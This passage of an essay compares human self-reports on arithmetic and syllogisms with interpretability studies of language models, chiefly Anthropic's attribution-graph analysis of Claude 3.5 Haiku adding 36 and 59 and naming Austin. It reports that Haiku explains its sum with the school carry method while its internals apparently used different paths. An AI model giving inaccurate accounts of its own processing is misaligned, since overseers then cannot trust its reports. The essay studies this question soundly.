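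Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that people can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. An acquaintance told them that he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They count this as a failure to report the process, because it doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's name. But if the report is true, it rules out the possibility that he recalled the maiden name directly. Someone who can list the intermediate results has therefore told us a good deal about which procedure they used.

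### Thinking aloud and explaining

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) starts from a fairly standard picture of memory, in which short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at once. Some of this passes into long-term memory, and the rest soon disappears. People can reliably report what they are attending to, and often what they attended to a moment ago. They can't report what they never attended to, and if an experimenter asks about it anyway, they will work out an answer that sounds right.

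Arithmetic shows which steps people can report. An adult who adds 3 and 4 probably just remembers that the answer is 7, so she has no intermediate result in mind to report. If she multiplies 17 by 45 by the school method, she has 315 (7 × 45) in mind before she deals with the 1 in the tens place and reaches 765. Someone who multiplies 45 by 20 and then subtracts three 45s gets 900 and 135 on the way to the same answer. So a person who mutters "315" halfway through has very probably not used the subtraction method, though she hasn't told us how she got 35 from 7 × 5. Ericsson and Simon expect reports to describe nothing finer than steps that take a second or two.

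Most of their case rests on a distinction between thinking aloud and explaining. People who think aloud say whatever is already passing through their minds, but asking them to explain gives them a new task, because they have to find reasons they may not have been attending to.

The experiments they review mostly support this. In one, 40 people who thought aloud while learning to tell patterns apart solved as many problems as 20 who worked in silence, though they took about 50% longer. In a study of mental multiplication, a person was not reliably slower when speaking every step than when working in silence. Explaining had larger effects. Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from peg to peg, and required some of them to state a reason for every move. These people solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and did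 much better on a harder puzzle afterwards. Requiring reasons can therefore help in teaching, but it also makes the reasons a poor record of how people normally solve the puzzle.

In their view, an explanation given afterward can still be good evidence if the experimenter asks immediately, asks about one particular occasion, and doesn't suggest an answer. A person who answers yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" could be guessing. But if she says without prompting that she first tried to get X, and X fits the problem and her other moves, it is hard to see how she could have said so without remembering it.

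Nisbett and Wilson, by contrast, mostly asked questions that participants couldn't have answered from memory. In one study, an experimenter told participants that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked them why. They had never compared themselves with anyone, so they had no answer to remember. People who read the job applicant's file couldn't have remembered the real effect of the spilled coffee either. That effect was a difference between people who read about the spill and people who didn't, and each person had seen only one file.

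This reply works well for thinking aloud, but I find it less convincing for explanations given afterwards, because of a 1931 experiment that both sides discuss. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord in motion, apparently by accident, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that those who didn't mention it described the solution as coming in a single step, while everyone who described several steps mentioned the hint. This is what one would expect if people report the steps they attended to.

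But Maier also showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the useful one had played no part. Ericsson and Simon can explain this as people filling a gap in memory with an inference, which their theory allows. But a listener may not be able to tell an inferred step from a remembered one, and the speakers apparently couldn't either.

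Defending self-reports can also become circular, because a defender can always explain a wrong report by saying that the person wasn't attending to the relevant information. Ericsson and Simon acknowledge that they need a theory of reports to interpret the data that will test that theory, and call this a bootstrap operation. Avoiding the circle requires evidence of the steps that doesn't come from the report, and in arithmetic the obvious candidate is how long people take to answer.

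### How children said they added

A child can add 3 and 6 by starting from the larger number and counting "6, 7, 8, 9". Psychologists call this the min strategy because the child counts up by the smaller, or minimum, number. If children always add this way, their solution times should rise in a straight line with the smaller number. Researchers had repeatedly found this pattern in Europe and North America, in both ordinary and special education, and many concluded that young children use the min strategy.

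Robert Siegler argued in 1987 that this was wrong. He gave addition problems to children from kindergarten to second grade, timed them, and asked how they had solved each problem. When he averaged the times over all trials, he found the usual straight line. But the children said they had counted up from the larger number in only 36% of trials. They said they had just known the answer in about as many. They also reported counting everything from one, breaking a problem into easier ones, and guessing.

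An invented example shows how an average can mislead here. Suppose that children remember the answer on 60% of trials, which always takes 2 seconds, and count on the other 40%, which takes 2 seconds plus 1 second for each count. If the smaller number is $m$, the average time is

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (2 + m) = 2 + 0.4m.$$

The averages form a perfect straight line, even though the children don't count on most trials and take longer than 0.4 seconds per count when they do. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that every child counts on every problem, at 0.4 seconds per count.

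Siegler then sorted the trials by what the children had said. On trials where they said they had counted on from the larger number, the size of the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, a better fit than for all the trials together. For every other strategy they reported, it accounted for less than 40%. The reports therefore predicted which trials would fit the regression line, and a six-year-old is unlikely to have a theory about that, even if they may have a theory that people add by counting.

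The children's times on counting trials followed the smaller number closely. This isn't easily explained by children noticing that an answer had been slow and saying "I counted", since other slow methods were also available. That habit might only make the counting trials slower on average. A better objection, based on Nisbett and Wilson's standard, is that an observer might have sorted many of the trials just as well, because young children often count aloud or on their fingers. Siegler's result is therefore strong evidence that the children's reports were accurate, but weaker evidence that they had privileged access.

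In his study, the times alone consistently supported a false theory, and the reports showed that it was false, even though psychologists had considered times more reliable than reports. The same problem affects other tasks. *Symbolic Number Ordering and its Underlying Strategies Examined Through Self-Reports* (2021) asked people how they judged whether three numbers were in order. They reported remembering the sequence on 45% of trials, breaking the problem into parts on 40%, and doing arithmetic on 10%. All three methods appeared in every condition, so every average time combined several methods.

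### Instructions and adult arithmetic

Adults' reports are harder to check, because adults are faster and don't use their fingers much. In *Give or Take* (2025), adults reported remembering the answer for 63% of additions, counting for 24%, and turning the problem into an easier one for about 10%. An earlier study by Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues found that adults reported remembering the answers to 71% of single-digit sums. These figures surprised psychologists who thought that practised adults nearly always remember such answers.

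Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft suspected that the experimenters' instructions had encouraged people to report calculating. In *Telling Stories* (2001), they gave adults simple arithmetic problems but varied the instructions. Some instructions favoured the view that people remember the answers, and others favoured the view that people work them out. Participants' reports shifted in the direction of the instructions, although the arithmetic was the same. A figure such as 71% therefore depends partly on what the experimenter said beforehand, not only on how adults do arithmetic.

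The instructions may have changed how people described their arithmetic, or how they did it. A person who hears that people often work sums out may start working them out herself. Her report could then be accurate but still misleading about how she adds outside the experiment.

The results in Smith-Chant and LeFevre's *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is* (2003) make this second possibility quite likely for some people. They gave 64 adults single-digit multiplication problems, telling them sometimes to be fast and sometimes to be accurate. Only half had to describe their solutions. The demands of the instructions most affected the people who were least fluent at arithmetic. *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects* (2015) likewise warns that having to report after every problem affects the errors and response times of less fluent people more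 than those of skilled people. So an experimenter who collects reports may overestimate the gap between the two groups.

This is a problem for Ericsson and Simon, though it does not refute their theory. People reported on specific problems straight after solving them, which is roughly what Ericsson and Simon recommend. Their theory does predict trouble with single-digit sums, because a quick answer from memory leaves no intermediate steps to report, and just knowing the answer may be hard to tell from calculating it very fast. One would expect a hint from the experimenter to sway people's reports especially in such cases.

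Bias in the children's reports would weaken Siegler's finding less than it would weaken the percentages. If children had labelled trials at random to please him, the trials they called counting would not have shown a clear counting pattern. Biased reports would blur the difference between the groups of trials, so a sharp difference in times is some evidence against bias. But that difference can't show that the overall share was exactly 36%, because an unsure child might still have leaned towards one label.

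Other researchers have looked for ways to check or avoid reports:

- They can disrupt one method and see whether the reports change. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (2023) describes people judging sums such as 7 + 4 = 12. When they also had a second task, or had to keep their speech busy (which gets in the way of silent counting), fewer reported counting and more reported remembering. This helped to explain why performance held up better than expected.
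- They can tell people which method to use. *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* (2014) had each person solve separate blocks of additions by remembering, by counting and by breaking them up. This removes the need to ask, as long as people obey, but it can't reveal what they would have done by themselves.
- They can replace the reports with an indirect measure. Metcalfe (2010) tested one such measure, from Catherine Thevenot and colleagues, and found that it missed at least one influence that researchers already knew to affect people's choice of method.

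Adding larger numbers gives people more steps to report. Lemaire and Brun, in *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, found that third and fifth graders used nine different strategies for problems such as 34 + 68. One child might add the tens to get 90 and the ones to get 12, and another might add 60 to 34 to get 94 and then add 8. A third might move 2 from the 34 to the 68 to make 70, then add the remaining 32. All three methods give 102 but produce different intermediate results. The explanation "I added the ones and carried the one", which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku also gives for adding 36 and 59, implies a particular order of steps and a particular intermediate result, so it can be wrong in ways that someone could detect, unlike "I added them", which can hardly be wrong.

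### One syllogism, worked twice

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each of which relates two classes by means of "all", "some", "none" or "some … not". Consider these premises:

- Some of the artists are beekeepers.
- All of the beekeepers are chemists.

It follows that some of the artists are chemists. To see this, we can draw two partly overlapping circles, one for the artists and one for the beekeepers. Some of the artists are beekeepers, so we put a cross in the overlap. All of the beekeepers are chemists, so we draw the chemists' circle around the whole of the beekeepers' circle. It may or may not include the rest of the artists, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. The cross is now inside all three circles, so at least one artist is a chemist. The method relies on an analogy between one region lying inside another and one class belonging to another. Stenning and Oberlander,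 in *Spatial inclusion and set membership*, describe this analogy as the basis of a long tradition of teaching logic with diagrams.

We can also solve the syllogism in sentences. Some artist, whom we can call Dora, is a beekeeper. All beekeepers are chemists, so Dora is a chemist. Since she is also an artist, some artist is a chemist.

In a 1995 study, Marilyn Ford asked people to think aloud while they solved syllogisms and to explain their solutions on paper. Some described or drew shapes in various spatial relations. Others treated the problem more like algebra and replaced one term with another, which in this example would mean changing "beekeepers" to "chemists" in the sentence about the artists. The two groups also performed differently, which suggested that their reports reflected a real difference in how they reasoned. Her results were a problem both for Johnson-Laird, who thought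 people generally reason with mental models, and for his opponents, who thought people generally use rules.

Later researchers collected written and spoken protocols and found the same two groups, but the groups differed little in accuracy or in the kinds of conclusion they drew. This removes the main outside support for the reports. Some people may really reason with shapes and others with words, and both methods may work equally well. Or everyone may reason in much the same way, and some people may be more inclined to describe it in spatial terms.

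### The same procedure in two formats

Stenning and Yule (1997), in *Image and language in human reasoning*, argue that the two groups might perform alike because the circle method and the sentence method can be versions of one abstract procedure, which they call individual identification. The reasoner finds a person who must exist if the premises are true, then works out what else must be true of that person. The cross and Dora both stand for this person. Both methods first use the premise about artists to establish that she exists, then use the premise about beekeepers to infer that she is a chemist.

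Yule (1996), in *Logic and Implementation in Human Reasoning*, had already worked this out in detail. His "source premise" supplies the individual, and his "conditional premise" adds a property to it. He presents the procedure in diagrams, in formal logic and as a computer program. Stenning and Yule also consider Johnson-Laird's mental models equivalent to a correctly interpreted diagram method. If they are right, much of the debate over whether people solve syllogisms with mental models or rules has been about how people write down the steps, not which steps they take.

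People can also use the same format in different procedures. Some psychologists in the 1970s and 1980s thought that people used circles without any cross, drawing every arrangement that fits each premise. "Some of the artists are beekeepers" fits four arrangements: the circles can partly overlap, either can lie inside the other, or they can coincide. "All of the beekeepers are chemists" fits two. The reasoner combines the arrangements in all eight pairings, several of which can go together in more than one way, and accepts a conclusion only if it holds in every resulting combination. This reasoner and the person who places a cross could both sincerely say "I pictured circles".

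Reasoning in sentences can vary just as much. Instead of reasoning about Dora, someone could suppose that no artist is a chemist. Since all beekeepers are chemists, no artist would then be a beekeeper. But some artists are beekeepers, so the supposition is false and some artists are chemists. This argument in words reaches the same conclusion without picking out an individual.

Someone who says "I pictured circles" may therefore be right about the format of their thinking without describing the procedure. Someone who says "I thought about an artist who keeps bees and asked what else she had to be" has described the procedure rather well but not the format, which may have been a cross in a circle, a woman in a veil or a string of words. Ford's categories are about format, which is less useful than procedure for finding out which steps led to the conclusion. People seem to find it natural to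 report format, perhaps because an image or an inner voice is easy to notice.

Reports about syllogisms are harder to test than reports about addition. A child who says "I counted" has named a procedure that implies a particular pattern of solution times, but "I used circles" implies no definite pattern until someone specifies what the person did with the circles. Stenning and Yule therefore conclude that psychologists will need much richer evidence than they had supposed to distinguish kinds of reasoning that feel different to the reasoner.

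According to Yule, the method of drawing every arrangement of circles would often require more combinations than people could plausibly keep in mind. The number of combinations also doesn't predict difficulty, since people find some syllogisms with many combinations fairly easy and others with few much harder. Both points are evidence against people using this method, whatever they say about circles.

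To look more directly at the steps, Stenning and Yule asked people to use all three classes to describe an individual who must exist, such as "an artist who is a beekeeper and a chemist", instead of asking for a conclusion with "all" or "some". Yule found that choosing between words like "all" and "some" had been a main cause of errors in the usual task, so some mistakes that theorists had blamed on the reasoning came from putting the answer into words. He also found that people tended to name the classes in the source premise first, as one would expect if they had started with the individual it supplies. In the case of Dora, that means naming "artist" and "beekeeper" before "chemist".

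This order is evidence about the procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's account of it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the distinction between source and conditional premises did not predict every order that people used. To explain the exceptions, Yule added a second, logically unsound process, whose effects are similar to those of reading "all A are B" as also meaning "all B are A". The order also doesn't show which format people used, because those who used circles and those who used sentences could both begin with the artist who keeps bees.

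Ball and Quayle (2009), in *Phonological and visual distinctiveness effects in syllogistic reasoning*, tried to find out what format people reason in without asking them. They used nonsense words as the classes in the syllogisms. Some sets, such as "harks", "paps" and "fids", sounded distinct, and others sounded much alike. People judged conclusions more accurately when the words sounded distinct. If they had turned the premises into a purely spatial layout, the sound of the words should not have mattered, so the result suggests that at least some of them kept the words in mind. But similar words are also easier to mix up while reading the premises, so the errors may have arisen before anyone started to reason.

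## Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's explanation of a sum with its internal activity. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic language model, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The arithmetic is right, and many schools teach this method, but the model's activations suggested that it had computed the sum differently.

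### Building an attribution graph

A model's feed-forward steps contain many small units called neurons, which are hard to interpret one by one because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a stand-in for these steps, made of up to 30 million units called features. They trained it to reproduce the outputs of the original steps, with a penalty for having many features active at once. In the largest stand-in for Haiku, only about 235 features were active per token, so each feature often responds to something a person can name, such as numbers ending in 6.

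The researchers name each feature by looking at what makes it active. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they ran them all and plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with one number along each side. A feature for sums near 92 shows up as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 shows up as regularly spaced dots. Earlier, when they relied on ordinary text, they mistook the second feature for one that responds to any sum ending in 5.

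An attribution graph is a diagram of which features contributed to one output on one prompt. To make it, the researchers run the prompt through the stand-in, keep the original model's attention fixed, and add a correction wherever the stand-in fails to match the original. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to a later feature $t$, then its contribution to $t$ is

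$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}.$$

The contributions to $t$, including those from the corrections, add up to its whole input. The researchers can therefore work backwards from the answer, 95, to find where each feature's input came from. The full graph is very large, so a program discards the parts that contribute least. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the features, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

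With the corrections, the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. But it could compute that output differently, so a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers strengthen or weaken a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### Two paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 contains a rough path and an exact one. On the rough path, features for the approximate size of the numbers feed one that responds to something near 36 plus something near 60, which in turn feeds features for a sum near 92. On the exact path, features for a final 6 and a final 9 feed one that responds to that pair of digits, which feeds features for a sum ending in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95. (The graph in *Circuit Tracing* also has a path of medium precision, so "two paths"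 is a simplification.)

A rough sum and a last digit are enough to determine the answer because different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, only one number that close to the estimate has the right last digit. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, which are 7 and 3 away, so the answer must be 95. A person who forgot to carry would get 85, but the rough path rules this out without a carry because its estimate of the whole sum already includes the ones digits. Each path raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and 95 fits both. The model probably doesn't search for the nearest number.

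Lindsey and colleagues call the 6-and-9 feature a lookup-table feature, because it works like one entry in a memorised addition table. It might seem simpler for the network to detect directly that the sum ends in 5, but Ameisen and colleagues show that a single feature can't do this. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold, and each number makes its own contribution to the total, say $u$ from the first number and $v$ from the second. Whatever these contributions are,

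$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)].$$

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both pass the threshold, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must too. A feature that responds to every sum of 5 therefore also responds to some sums of 4 or 6, so the network needs an intermediate step that picks out narrower sets of inputs.

Interventions on the original model mostly matched the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the exact path weakened, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly active, and the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the ones digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate size weakened the rough path and didn't affect the exact one.

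The 6-and-9 feature is also active in text without a plus sign, such as a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995, which the model predicted correctly. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-and-9 feature with the one for two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit, even outside arithmetic exercises.

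### Checking the explanation step by step

The first graph came from a bare sum, but the explanation came from a conversation, and the model might have used the school method only there. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also traced the 95 in the conversation, and found the same features as in the first graph. They didn't trace the words of the explanation, so the second graph doesn't show what produced them.

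The explanation partly matches the graph. The model does use a stored fact about 6 and 9, but the feature supplies only the final 5, not the 15 in the explanation. The graph shows neither a carried 1 nor the sum 3 + 5 + 1. The rough path works with the approximate sizes of 36 and 59, so it has no separate 3 and 5 to add. The explanation also puts the ones before the tens, but the two paths run in parallel.

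The experiment with the year is consistent with a carry. Both 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 carry a 1, so a model that used the school method would also have gone from 1995 to 1998. It would also have answered 98 after the researchers suppressed the 6. The features for a sum near 92 are better evidence against a carry, because they stayed mostly active while the exact path was weak. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the sum of the ones, so disrupting the ones should have disrupted the tens too.

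A more decisive test would be to swap the 6-and-9 feature for one that also gives a final 5 but no carry, such as a feature for 2 and 3. The answer should drop to 85 if the carry comes from the ones-digit path, and stay at 95 if the rough path determines the tens digit. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta. They gave it 347 + 231, which makes 578, and replaced the activity of the neurons tied to the ones digit with their activity on 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a 1. If those neurons also passed on the carry, the answer should have moved to 582. It moved mainly towards 572, which has the new ones digit and the old tens digit, so the carry seems to come from somewhere else, at least in this model.

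Haiku might still compute a carry that the graph leaves out. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from these. The corrections represent parts of the computation that the researchers can't interpret. The method also keeps attention fixed, so it can't show why the model attends where it does.

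The gap about attention matters because *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Peixu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a few attention heads control the carry. Intervening on Mistral-7B as it ran raised its accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%. If Haiku has heads like these, its graph could miss them. But they would have to work alongside the two visible paths, which are already enough to give 95 and which change the answer when researchers disturb them.

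A transformer can also learn to carry without writing anything down. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers and give only the answer. With spaces between the digits, the best network got 89% of the answers exactly right, compared with 1% without spaces. In the successful networks, the activations just before an output digit lay on a ring, and their position on the ring matched the number carried into that column. When the researchers copied this state from a problem with a different carry, one of the middle digits changed to fit the new carry in up to 84% of cases. The experiment couldn't tell whether the copied state held the carry itself or the column's total after the carry. These results show that Haiku's explanation describes something a network could have done, but they aren't evidence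 that Haiku carries, because these networks practised only multiplication, in a format that suited carrying.

Haiku's explanation could also be read as a justification of its answer, in which case it isn't false. Teachers ask "How did you get that?" when they want a pupil to show that an answer is right, and Haiku's reply does this. But the school method justifies 95 however the model computed it, so on this reading the reply isn't evidence about the model's procedure. This reading also fits the wording badly, because the reply describes in the first person and the past tense what the model did. As an account of the computation, the reply is right that 6 and 9 mattered and very probably wrong about the carry and the tens.

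### Why the model describes the school method

Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations by people who carried the 1, so it learned to write similar explanations. Those explanations don't show how a network can get from 36 + 59 to 95 in a single pass through its layers. The model learned that separately, as training adjusted its weights in whatever way made the right answer more likely, and the two paths were the result. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their judgements.

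The idea is plausible, but the conversation about 36 + 59 doesn't test it. One test would be to train two copies of a model on texts that teach different methods of addition, such as carrying for one and rounding to the nearest ten for the other. If Lindsey and colleagues are right, the copies might well explain their sums differently even if they calculate them the same way.

Anthropic also writes that Claude seems to be unaware of its strategies. This goes further than the evidence, which is one brief answer to one brief question. A model could have some information about its own calculation and still give the textbook answer, because people normally answer such a question that way. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to work out facts about its own output, such as what its second word would be, from an ability to report on its internal mechanism. A model needs information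 about the mechanism to explain correctly how it computed a sum, so it could be good at predicting its own answers and still explain them incorrectly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own states is mixed.

Siegler's comparison of children's reports with their solution times suggests a better design. Researchers could ask a model to explain hundreds of sums, including some it has probably memorized, and check whether its explanations change when the attribution graphs do.

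### Other accounts of addition

Researchers who have studied the internals of other models describe several different methods of addition. None is quite the method taught in school, but Haiku's explanation would be more accurate for some than for others.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied versions of Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J, and concluded that they rely on a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for correct arithmetic. Most of these neurons work like narrow rules. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the right answer, 158, along with the scores of about thirty wrong ones, and other neurons raise the score of 158 through different rules. The researchers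 classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics, though a neuron's activity only had to overlap with a rule by more than 60% to count.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J and Pythia too, along with a slightly newer Llama, but described something much more orderly. They found that a model's activations for a number $a$ roughly follow a shape they call a helix. It consists of a straight line, on which $a$ has its ordinary place, and four circles with coordinates

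$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Each circle returns to its start after $T$ steps, so a number's position on the $T = 10$ circle gives its last digit, and its position on the $T = 2$ circle shows whether it is even. The researchers propose that the model adds by combining the two numbers' positions around each circle, a method they call the Clock algorithm. Replacing GPT-J's activations for a number with the fitted helix had about 86% as much effect on the answer as using the real activations.

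The two studies share two models, so a difference between models can't explain why their accounts differ. Much of the difference is that one account describes single neurons and the other describes the helix as a whole. A neuron active for even results could be responding to the helix's circle with $T = 2$, and one active for results from 150 to 180 could be responding to its line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with waves that had the helix's periods, and the fits gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. Many of the heuristics may therefore describe how single neurons respond to a helix. Ameisen and colleagues found some exceptions in Haiku, such as features for numbers that start with 9, which waves don't describe well.

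Researchers still disagree about whether the steps happen in a particular order. Nikankin and colleagues think that the heuristics add up in no particular order, without a single coherent algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that GPT-J first builds a helix for the sum, in layers 14 to 18, and then turns it into an answer in the later layers. But they couldn't isolate the operation that combines two helices into one, which is the central step of the Clock algorithm, and they allow that the models may also use other methods.

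Haiku may also represent numbers on a helix. In a later review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that training encourages a stand-in to preserve information but not geometric shape, so it can break up a smooth helix into what look like separate entries in a lookup table. They also point out that a graph for one sum shows how the model handled that sum, but doesn't directly show how it adds any two numbers. If there is a helix behind Haiku's lookup-table features, the two paths would be a less complete description of its procedure, but its explanation about carrying would be no more accurate.

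Haiku's explanation would be more accurate if the model handled each digit position separately, because it would then actually add the 3 and the 5. Baeumel and colleagues found groups of neurons in several models that seem to handle the ones, tens and hundreds separately. When they ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 with the ones neurons' activity taken from 261 + 512, the answer changed from 578 to 573. However, the separation is far from complete. Across many such swaps in Llama 3 8B, the answer changed to the expected one 51% of the time for the ones, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds, and the rates were lower in a larger Llama.

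These circuits may also be more like a rough path than they look. Outside their carry experiments, Baeumel and colleagues used only sums without carries, where the leading digit of the answer depends only on the leading digits of the two numbers. A neuron that is active for results from 900 to 999 could belong to a circuit for the hundreds digit or to a path that estimates the size of the answer. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some of the heuristics are fragments of digit circuits. Sums such as 36 + 59, where the carry changes the tens digit, would better distinguish the two accounts.

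Models that write one digit at a time have a different problem, because they have to choose the first digit before writing the others. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose that these models look ahead only one column. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the ones carry. A model that looks ahead only to the tens has to guess between 3 and 4. Mistral and two Gemma 2 models made many of their errors on sums like this.

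The researchers calculate that a model with this limitation should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, treating the 19 possible totals of two digits as equally common. But 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add to 9, so the figure should be about 95% if the digits are evenly spread. The larger Gemma 2 model got 98.8% right, which suggests it sometimes uses information from digits further along.

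The table applies each account to 36 + 59. Outside the Haiku study, the researchers used other models and mostly other sums.

| Account | Models | What it implies for 36 + 59 | What the explanation would get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough and exact paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Combine a sum near 92 with a final 5 | The role of 6 and 9 |
| Bag of heuristics | Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J | Add up support from many narrow rules | Perhaps the role of 6 and 9 |
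| Helix | GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3.1 | Combine positions on circles | None of the steps |
| Digit circuits | Llama 3, Olmo 2, Gemma 2 | Add ones and tens separately, with the carry handled elsewhere | The two additions, and perhaps the carry |
| One-digit lookahead | Mistral, Gemma 2, Llama 3 | See that 6 + 9 will carry, write 9, then write 5 | The steps, but not their order |

### Newer models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told it to write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. In most errors, the model had either misaligned the two numbers' columns or misjudged a borderline carry, by carrying when a column added to 9 or failing to carry when it added to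 10. These two kinds of error made up 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors were much more common when a column's digits added to 9 or 10 than when they added to other totals. Someone who adds column by column and sometimes forgets to carry should forget about as often when a column adds to 15 as when it adds to 10. The observed pattern would be expected from a model that estimates whether a column will overflow, just as people with a blurred mental line confuse neighbouring items. But one-digit lookahead also predicts trouble with columns that add to 9, so these errors fit both accounts. Some of the models can write out reasoning before they answer, so the errors may not all come from sums done in a single pass. The study examined the models' answers, so it can't show whether they would have explained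 them correctly.

One version of Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code and usually computed the sum with a short Python script. A model that does this can report the script as its explanation, and anyone with access to the record can check whether the script ran.

Asking a newer model how it adds 36 and 59 would prove little, even if it described its method correctly. The Anthropic study has been public since March 2025, so a newer model's training data may include the finding that Claude estimates the sum and works out the last digit separately. The model could repeat this account, just as Haiku repeated the school method, whether or not it adds that way. A person who has read the study could give the same answer, so the answer would also fail Nisbett and Wilson's test of whether a reasoner knows more than an outsider.

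*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly requires that a report depend on the model's internal states beyond what the input alone provides. A memorised explanation would be the same whatever happened inside the model during the sum. Researchers could get round this by changing the calculation without changing the conversation. For example, they could replace the 6-and-9 feature with one that responds to 7 and 8, then ask the model how it got its answer. The answer should still be 95, because 7 + 8 also ends in 5. Nothing in the conversation or the published study would suggest 7 and 8, so an explanation that mentioned them would have to come from the altered state.

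Even then, the swapped feature might just have made the model more likely to write "7" and "8". *Can LLMs Introspect?* therefore also requires the model to represent something about its own processing, for example that its answer was a guess or that something had interfered with its normal calculation.

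## The capital of the state containing Dallas: steps that are never written

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition was very probably wrong about the carry. For a question about state capitals, the obvious explanation is probably right but incomplete. Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin, so the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. The schema is "x is in state y, the capital of y is z, therefore the capital of the state containing x is z". The answer is $g(f(x))$, where $f$ takes a city to its state and $g$ takes a state to its capital. Researchers call this a two-hop question because it combines two facts, and they call the middle item, Texas, the bridge.

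A model could answer by finding the state and then looking up its capital. Or it could use a single stored link from Dallas to Austin, since the two names often appear together in text. Either way, the model writes "Austin" without writing "Texas".

### Texas on the way to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". They made an attribution graph, as they did for 36 + 59. In the graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" feed a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and this group both feed features that make the word "Austin" more likely.

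To test this, the researchers suppressed each group of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features that promote capitals as answers, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital features, Haiku named something that wasn't a capital. One part of the network therefore seems to supply the state while another supplies the kind of answer.

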